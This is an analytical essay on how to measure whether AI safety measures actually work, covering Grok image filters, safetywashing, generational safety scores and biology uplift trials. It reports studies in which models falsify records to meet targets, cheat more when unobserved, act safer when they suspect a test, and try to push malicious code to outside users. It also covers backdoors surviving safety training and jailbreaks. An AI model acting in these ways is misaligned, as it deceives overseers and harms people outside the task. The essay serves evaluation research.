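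On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer undress real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the best before-and-after count. In a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 per cent.

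A fall of that size in two weeks makes it likely that X's restrictions had a large effect, but other things changed too. Paying users went from making 22 per cent of image requests to nearly all of them, and they may ask for different pictures than free users do. Musk had warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. France and Britain had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Some users may have stopped asking. The second count ended on the day X announced its ban on undressing people in images, so it measures the effect of that ban only if X had switched it on before the announcement.

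A fading craze explains a drop in the number of images better than it explains a drop in the sexualised share. Researchers could separate the filter's effect from a fall in demand by counting requests as well as images. There would be fewer requests to undress someone if users lost interest, and Grok would fulfil a smaller fraction of those requests if the filter worked. AI Forensics collected 50,000 image requests during the first period, so the data for the "before" half of this comparison exists.

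After the restrictions took effect, nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. The Independent reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 29 of 43 in a second round in late January, and that OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests. The drop from 82 to 67 per cent could easily be due to chance. Because Reuters ran no round before the restrictions, the test shows that they left large gaps but not how much they reduced compliance.

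CIR's *Grok’d* notes that people have abused rival image tools "far less visibly" and infers that basic safeguards work. This is weak evidence because those tools don't post their pictures on a social network, so abuse of them would be less visible even without safeguards.

The restrictions on X also did not cover Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material. If users moved there, a count taken only on X overstates the reduction, much as a rain gauge in the target area overstates the gain if seeding only moves rain there from elsewhere.

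In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show how to test whether activity moves to other sites. In 2025 a notorious deepfake site closed just as the United States was making it a crime to share such images. They compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of untreated cases (here, sections for other kinds of pornography) that approximates what would have happened without the closure and the law. Both sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose on all three forums. The comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, but it accounts for general changes in the forums' traffic, which a before-and-after count would not.

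### Five hundred blocked requests

The number of requests a filter blocks is easy to collect and sounds impressive. At the 0.05 per cent rate of Anthropic's latest filter, a service would block 500 requests in every million. The invented breakdown below shows how little that number might mean.

| Blocked request | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmless, and blocked by mistake | 470 |
| Made out of curiosity or to test the filter | 20 |
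| Serious, but the user got the information elsewhere | 6 |
| Serious, but the user would have failed even with the answer | 3 |
| Serious, and the filter prevented the harm | 1 |
| Total | 500 |

The filter prevents one harmful act for every 500 requests it blocks. That could still be well worth it if the act is terrible enough. But if a poor update doubled the number of mistaken blocks, the company could report 970 blocked requests without preventing any more harm. If the filter instead discouraged serious users from trying, it would block fewer requests while preventing more harm.

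A company can fill in the first row quite easily. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter for a month as a "shadow deployment", in which software typically scores live traffic without acting on it. The model therefore finishes its answer, and reviewers can read a random sample of flagged exchanges to see what the filter would have stopped. The remaining rows depend on what people do next, which reviewers can't determine from transcripts.

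### Leaving the filter to chance

A company could measure a filter's effect on people by switching it on for a random share of its users and following both groups. Users are a better unit than requests because someone whose first attempt fails can try again. The analysis should be by intention to treat, as in Israel 4, so that users who get around the filter still count as part of the filtered group. The company would also need an outcome it could measure the same way in both groups, such as complaints from victims or, with consent, a later survey of users' health. It couldn't use blocked requests, since the control group has none.

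AI companies have far more cases than cloud seeders did. If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000 and the filter halves that rate, a trial would need about 5 million users in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. For catastrophes that have never happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, no number of users would be enough, and researchers must measure an earlier step instead.

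No company or regulator appears to have published such a trial of a harm filter, though companies may well run them privately. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field test of warnings shown beside risky chatbot replies, comes fairly close. But everyone in it had one week without warnings, then one week with them, so it is another before-and-after comparison.

Businesses already use the stronger design to measure sales. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment that ran for 153 days on 100 websites and randomly assigned visitors to get a sales chatbot or no chatbot. This let the researchers measure how much revenue the chatbot added.

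The medical trial described in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) is a closer model. It first randomised 179 doctors, then randomised which patients of two thirds of those doctors could use a chatbot. The researchers took some outcomes from medical records. None of the remaining doctors' patients had the chatbot, so those patients are a clean control even if the other doctors change how they treat everyone after meeting patients who have used it. A trial of image filters could similarly randomise whole regions or communities, because users share tricks and pictures with one another.

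The obvious objection to a controlled trial is that it leaves the control group unprotected. Many of the potential victims are not users and have not agreed to take part, such as a woman whose photograph somebody gives to Grok. I think this objection rules out a trial for sexual images of children or help with weapons.

The objection to withholding a safeguard at random is much weaker where nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. A filter that cuts off a distressed person and shows a hotline number might help, or might end the only conversation that person was willing to have. Companies also often introduce changes gradually, and choosing at random who gets them first need not lengthen the average wait. As in the seeding proposal by Gabriel and Changnon, everyone could get some treatment, with the version chosen at random. A company could also randomise only borderline requests, where its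 filter's classifications are least certain, and appoint an outside committee to stop the trial early if one group does clearly worse.

Regulators can still collect better comparisons where a random draw would be wrong. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Regulators could ask services for weekly counts of nudification requests, and of how many they fulfilled, inside and outside the EU for the months before and after the ban. Countries without a ban would be an imperfect control, because a company may apply the same restrictions everywhere, but they would help separate the law's effect from a worldwide loss of interest.

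## Safety scores that rise from one model generation to the next

New AI models often get better safety scores than the models they replace. The UK government gave an example when it announced the first trends report from its AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

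Newer models are usually more capable, so they make fewer mistakes of many kinds, including dangerous ones. The right counterfactual baseline is therefore an equally capable new model without the new safety work. Companies rarely build one, so researchers have tried to use other models to estimate how much of a rise in safety scores comes from general ability.

### A score for general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave this problem its usual name. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests allow it, they took 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread, and combined them into one number per model:

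ability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled score on one test, and the weights w make the total vary as much as possible between models. This total is called the first principal component. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the total captured about 71 per cent of the variation in all 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

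Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by each safety score, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

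For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.82, and the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A safety test with a correlation of 0.8 therefore ranks models much as another ability test would. The table shows some of the results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
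|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical choices in text games | −0.50 |
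| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge related to weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests measured something close to general ability. On others, more capable models did worse. Worse scores are almost inevitable on tests of weapons knowledge, since a model that knows more biology will also know more dangerous biology, but they are not inevitable on tests of sycophancy.

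If more capable models are no harder to jailbreak, and perhaps slightly easier, general ability is unlikely to explain the 40-fold improvement in the UK government's example. Safety work probably explains most of it, though Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and used stock attacks instead of skilled testers.

The scoring formula can matter as much as the test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score because it is more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier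 score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

### What a correlation leaves open

A model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, even if the improvement came from general ability. A high correlation between ability and safety also doesn't show that safety work was unnecessary. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would make ability and safety rise together even if ability did nothing for safety. A safety technique that works better in larger models would have the same effect, and without it both the correlation and the safety would disappear.

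Ren and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also tested 27 base models, which had no refusal training. Scores in these models still correlated with ability, at 0.64 for MT-Bench, 0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy, and later safety training can't explain those correlations.

Their position is also more moderate than their title suggests. They grant that truthfulness and accuracy have value, but argue that properties which improve with scale will probably keep improving, so safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. They accept that a new technique can deserve credit for making safety rise with scale. They object when a developer claims to have made a model safer but safety has risen no more than gains in ability usually raise it. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one half of a bias test as a safety measure. That half correlates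 with ability at 0.77, and the test's designers included it only to check ordinary question answering.

They are right about such claims, but their advice on research priorities is more debatable, because people use today's models and may suffer harm before a larger one arrives.

### Adjusting for ability

A correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. To estimate one, an evaluator could fit a line through older models and use it to predict a new model's safety score from its ability, much as seeding companies predict a target area's snow from a control area. Suppose the line is

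predicted safety = 40 + 0.5 × ability

and ability rises from 60 to 80 between generations. The predicted safety score rises from 70 to 80. If the old model scored 70 and the new one scores 84, the raw gain is 14 points, of which 10 are what the line would predict from ability alone and 4 are extra.

The 4 points capture only part of the effect of safety work. The older models had safety training too, so the line already includes the usual amount of it, and the adjusted figure shows only whether the new model does better than that. Ability is also an imperfect control variate, because safety training can change it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites experiments in which training on human preferences lowered the ability scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of larger ones.

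In robot planning, researchers have been able to separate the two more directly. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 models tasks such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. A program checked each plan for whether it worked and whether it triggered a danger, so no AI judge was involved. The share of tasks with a plan that was both workable and safe came very close to

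safe plans = planning ability × danger avoidance

where planning ability is the share of plans that work, and danger avoidance is the share that avoid danger whether or not they work. Part of the close fit is automatic, since a plan has to work to count as safe. But the formula is still useful for dividing up a gain.

Llama's 3-billion-parameter model made workable plans for 0.5 per cent of the tasks and avoided danger in 41.4 per cent. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 and 52.0 per cent. The formula gives 0.2 per cent safe plans for the small model and 27.3 per cent for the large one. If danger avoidance had stayed at 41.4 per cent, the large model would still have reached 21.7 per cent, so better planning alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain. Without better planning, better danger avoidance would have added almost nothing.

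The 18 open models as a group show the same pattern. For each tenfold increase in size, planning ability rose by about 27 percentage points and danger avoidance by 4.5. Three proprietary models that reason before answering avoided danger in 71 to 81 per cent of plans, compared with 38 to 57 per cent for the open models. Neither reasoning nor proprietary training seems enough by itself, because open reasoning models and other proprietary models stayed below 57 per cent. Something in how those three models were made evidently helped, but their developers haven't disclosed enough to identify it.

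Planning ability can't rise much further. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to make a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but more than 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. Any large gain in its safety score would have to come from making fewer dangerous plans.

### When ability and safety part ways

Better planning helps a model carry out harmless instructions safely, but it may not make the model behave well when misconduct would serve its goal. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.45 between ability and safety. When the researchers added 19 newer and more varied models, the correlation weakened to −0.16 across all 40. Among the 19 added models alone, it was 0.07.

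Chance could explain this change. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.25 to 0.78, and the interval for all 40 models includes the original figure. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that ability makes models behave worse, or that it has stopped doing so, but it counts against the idea that ability reliably makes them behave better.

A model's developer seemed to matter more than its ability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for ability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the safety rankings. Training choices may therefore have a real effect, but most developers contributed only a few models.

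The same audit shows how small samples can mislead. Two safety tests seemed to conflict when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of random sets of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the early result could have arisen by chance, like the lucky subgroups in the Colorado seeding trials.

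AgentHarm, one of the tests, scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model can seem safe because it is incompetent, as with base models that fail to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, had the safest score. On another test, which involved telling dangerous records of AI activity from harmless ones, it labelled 96 per cent of the harmless records dangerous. A more capable successor that attempted harmful tasks just as often would complete more of each task and get a worse AgentHarm score, so adjusting for ability could make the successor look better instead of worse.

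### Nine models and their successors

Comparing each model with its own successor avoids some of the differences between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for nine product families, including models released in 2026. It uses 40 scenarios in which an AI agent can reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients and called this a data correction.

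Each scenario came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to hit the target and one that only made the target attractive. A panel of AI judges scored every run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as deliberate misconduct.

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
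| MiniMax | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| Kimi | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |

Misconduct rates fell in five model families and rose in four. Of these changes, only the increases for GPT and Grok were too large to be explained by sampling error. Average severity scores fell clearly for Gemini, GLM and MiniMax, so their newer models may do less damage, even though the drops in their misconduct rates could be due to chance.

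Both models in a pair faced the same scenarios, but Li and colleagues ran each version of a scenario only once per model. They also did not adjust for ability, which could raise or lower the rate because a more capable agent might find an honest solution more often or notice more loopholes.

Ignorance of right and wrong explains little of the misconduct. The newer Grok model rated 46 of its own 49 bad runs unethical when the researchers asked it to judge them. This fits Ren and colleagues' results, in which more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but worse at acting on them in MACHIAVELLI. A company that reports only tests of moral recognition could therefore show steady progress while its models' conduct got worse.

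Sycophancy also did not fall steadily from one generation of Google's Gemini models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored replies from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more flattery and false agreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, the 2.5 generation did clearly worse, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview got the best score and was also the judge, though Keough found no clear sign that it favoured its own replies. Instructing the models to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average across all of them from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any between generations.

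### How much safety work a larger model needs

Canale took a different approach to the question of whether ability makes safety work unnecessary. Instead of comparing the scores of finished models, he fixed a safety target and measured how much training it took to reach it at each model size. He fitted the results with

B = a × N^α

where B is the computing power spent on safety training, N is the size of the model, and a and α are the numbers that fit best. If α is below 1, the work grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, the work grows faster and eventually takes up a growing share of the developer's effort. (This assumes that the budget for safety grows in proportion to model size.)

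Canale specified the analysis in advance and ran it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He got a fourth exponent from an earlier set of public data on text classifiers.

| Problem | Exponent, α | Extra safety training for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | about 11% less |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
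| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 8 times as much, but very uncertain |

Larger models needed no more computing power than smaller ones to reach the target for false answers. Much of this advantage arose because the larger models gave fewer false answers before the training began. When Canale set the target relative to each model's initial error rate, the advantage was much smaller. General ability therefore explains part of this advantage, as Ren and colleagues would expect for truthfulness, but the models still needed training to reach the target.

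The other results are less reassuring. Canale classed sycophancy as undetermined because he could not tell from the data whether its exponent was below 1. He also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Training removed it quickly when he knew the trigger, but at four of the five model sizes it survived general safety training that did not target it. Even for false answers and risky dispositions, the exponent rose towards 1 among the largest models, so extrapolating from small models could make fixing these problems look too easy. The experiments used one training method per problem and simple two-choice questions, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

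Still, a fixed target is a better way to study the value of safety work than a correlation across released models, because the researcher controls how much safety training each model gets. It also shows how a new generation can improve on some safety measures and get worse on others. A developer that spent three times as much on every problem for a model ten times larger would improve on false answers, stay level on risky dispositions, and probably get worse on sycophancy.

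### Models that suspect a test

All of these comparisons are valid only if a test measures the same thing in old and new models. That is becoming less certain because newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

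A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a test only when readings of the model's internal activity connect its awareness of being tested to a choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of tests met this standard for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

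This could create a large false improvement. Suppose two generations behave identically, each misbehaving in 20 per cent of cases when it suspects nothing and in 5 per cent when it suspects a test. If the older model suspects a test 30 per cent of the time, its measured rate is

0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 5% = 15.5%

If the newer model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, its measured misbehaviour rate is 5.6 per cent. Misbehaviour appears to have fallen by almost two thirds, although the two models would behave the same in real use. Adjusting for ability would not reliably fix this, since test awareness may affect some safety tests and not others. The effect is like that of the trees growing up around a rain gauge, except that it changes the newer model's readings more than the older one's.

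A small experiment suggests the problem is real. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
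|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Reduction from 5.1 to 5.2 | 40% | 87% |

The newer version cheated less whether or not the models were told about the test, but the apparent improvement more than doubled when they were told. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

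Awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in OpenAI's tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A new model could therefore score better just by guessing more accurately what the test is for. Peralice's extra line fits this explanation, since it mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

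In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software used by people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested.

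Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, since the behaviour may not carry over to real use.

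Evaluators can't solve the problem by keeping only the cases where a model shows no suspicion of being tested. If a model considers the possibility 96 per cent of the time, only about four cases in 100 would remain, and those would probably be the least realistic guide to how it handles an obvious temptation. A lack of visible suspicion is also becoming harder to interpret. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

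A fairer comparison would give the old and new models the same tasks and randomize whether each prompt mentions a test and what the test is said to measure. If the new model is safer under every description, awareness of being tested is a less likely explanation for its better score. OpenAI's comparison with real use is a useful second check, and Hsu and Arnesen say the company is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Publishing that gap for both generations would show whether a rise in test scores was matched by safer decisions for actual users.

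## Novices with and without AI: how much harm there is to prevent

Safer answers prevent harm only if they change what a user manages to do. A person refused by one chatbot still has search engines, textbooks, videos and other companies' chatbots. The counterfactual baseline for harm is what that person could do with these other tools. Researchers estimate it by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, and they call the difference in performance "uplift".

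### The ceiling on a safeguard

Let a person succeed at a dangerous task with probability U using an unguarded AI system, G using a guarded one, and I using the internet alone. Then

benefit of the safeguard = U − G

Guarded users who get no help can go back to the internet, so G should be no lower than I. This gives the benefit a ceiling:

U − G ≤ U − I

However good a filter is, it can't prevent more harm than the unguarded system adds.

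Suppose 1,000 people attempt the task, U is 10 per cent and I is 4 per cent. A filter keeps 900 of them from getting any help from the AI, so they use the internet instead, and 36 succeed. The other 100 get past the filter, and 10 succeed.

| Tools available | Successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Unguarded AI | 100 |
| Guarded AI | 46 |
| Internet alone | 40 |

The filter prevents 54 of the 60 successes it could have prevented. A company that applied its 90 per cent blocking rate to all 100 successes would claim to have prevented 90, but 36 of those would have happened anyway. If U were 5 per cent, the same filter would block just as many people but prevent only 9 successes.

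The ceiling assumes that a failed attempt with the guarded system leaves the user no worse off. G could fall below I if the system wasted weeks of the user's time, or if the company called the police.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and together modeled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries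 in search results.

The trial comes close to measuring U and I because the models ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues mention no other change to the models, so ordinary refusal training was probably still in place. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The pre-specified main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

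Only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, too few to establish whether the AI helped. The AI group did no better than the group without AI, but two more successes would have put it ahead. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the interval is consistent with a rate with AI of under 2 to about 17 per cent. The maximum reduction from a safeguard could therefore be zero or more than 10 percentage points.

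The planners had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Like Israel 4, it was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

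The secondary results look better for AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant in the full groups. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). The full-group comparison is safer to rely on because it is by intention to treat, meaning that it keeps everyone in their assigned group regardless of attendance.

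The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17 and reports a positive trend. Either count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps come in sequences, and a group that happens to start well will tend to lead at every later step too.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the trial's best single estimate, though they turned to this analysis because so few people had finished.

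Participants' opinions were a poor guide to uplift. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### The same kind of people at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a study without a laboratory. The study gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI.

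AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracy. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

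On one of the eight sets, AI users did no better than the others, with average scores of 53 and 58 per cent. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this set, and they think this removed most of the advantage because AI users no longer gained from help in finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so access to the paper may not fully explain the result. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also caught up once they had the right abstract. Better alternatives raise I, which leaves less harm for a safeguard to prevent.

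Participants with AI used models with their usual safeguards, and 89.6 per cent of them gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming those safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. This goes further than their evidence, because participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention, and some of the problems may not have been the kind that models refuse.

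The 12 points of uplift that remained are better evidence that the safeguards let some help through, but the study measured only G and I. The safeguards prevented nothing if unguarded models would also have brought novices to 17 per cent, but they prevented most of the possible uplift if unguarded models would have brought novices to 40 per cent. A third group using helpful-only models would have shown how much uplift the safeguards prevented.

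Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, because users can easily recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. Wrong answers could push G below I. However, the study did not compare the two kinds of response, and a model that gave deliberately wrong answers would also mislead honest researchers and doctors.

### Why both results can be right

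To make something in a laboratory, a person has to know what to do and be able to do it. Suppose that after eight weeks 60 per cent of people with the internet but without AI know enough, compared with 90 per cent of people with AI, and that one in ten of those who know enough in each group can carry out the work.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Know enough | 60% | 90% |
| Finish the work | 6% | 9% |

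A written test would show a gap of 30 points, and a laboratory trial would show a gap of 3. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', a 3-point gap would mean about five successes against seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A safeguard that removed the entire knowledge advantage would prevent 3 successes for every 100 people who tried, not 30.

The advantage in knowledge may also have shrunk before the laboratory trial ended, because eight weeks is long enough to learn a good deal from videos. AI also gave poor help with some of the hardest parts. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced wrong designs in one task, and that AI users requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

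Both groups probably did better in the laboratory trial than they would outside it, because the organisers provided the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Somebody acting alone would have to arrange all of this, which would lower both U and I. A person with some training may gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Neither study tested such people, and they may be the more worrying group.

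### As the models improve

Both studies used models from 2025, which newer ones have far surpassed. The maximum number of successes a safeguard can prevent rises with U. In the earlier example, if U rose from 10 to 30 per cent and I stayed at 4 per cent, the same filter would prevent 234 successes per 1,000 people instead of 54. A null result for an old model is therefore a weak reason to drop the safeguards on a new one.

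Written tasks suggest that U has risen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of a non-expert writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times higher with AI (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The tasks differed, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure how much models improved.

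Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported those odds as "almost five times more likely". The actual increase in likelihood depends on the success rate without AI, which the institute did not give in its summary. If 10 per cent succeeded without AI, odds 4.7 times higher would mean 34 per cent succeeded with it, or 3.4 times as many. If half succeeded without AI, 82 per cent would succeed with it, or 1.6 times as many. Transformer also quotes the institute's internal finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model. That finding is evidence about U, but uplift also depends on how many would succeed without a model.

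In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with a version of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible fatal errors each plan contained. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than an internet-only group, but that group had only six people.

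Each of those errors would have made the whole procedure fail, and every plan contained at least one. The drop from 6.6 fatal errors to 4.3 shows real progress in knowledge, but it may not change the chance of success at all. It could matter a great deal later, because a model that removes the last few errors would turn plans that always fail into plans that sometimes work. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than users of Opus 4.6, but they also had an extra day to work. The groups were small, so the differences between models are only rough estimates.

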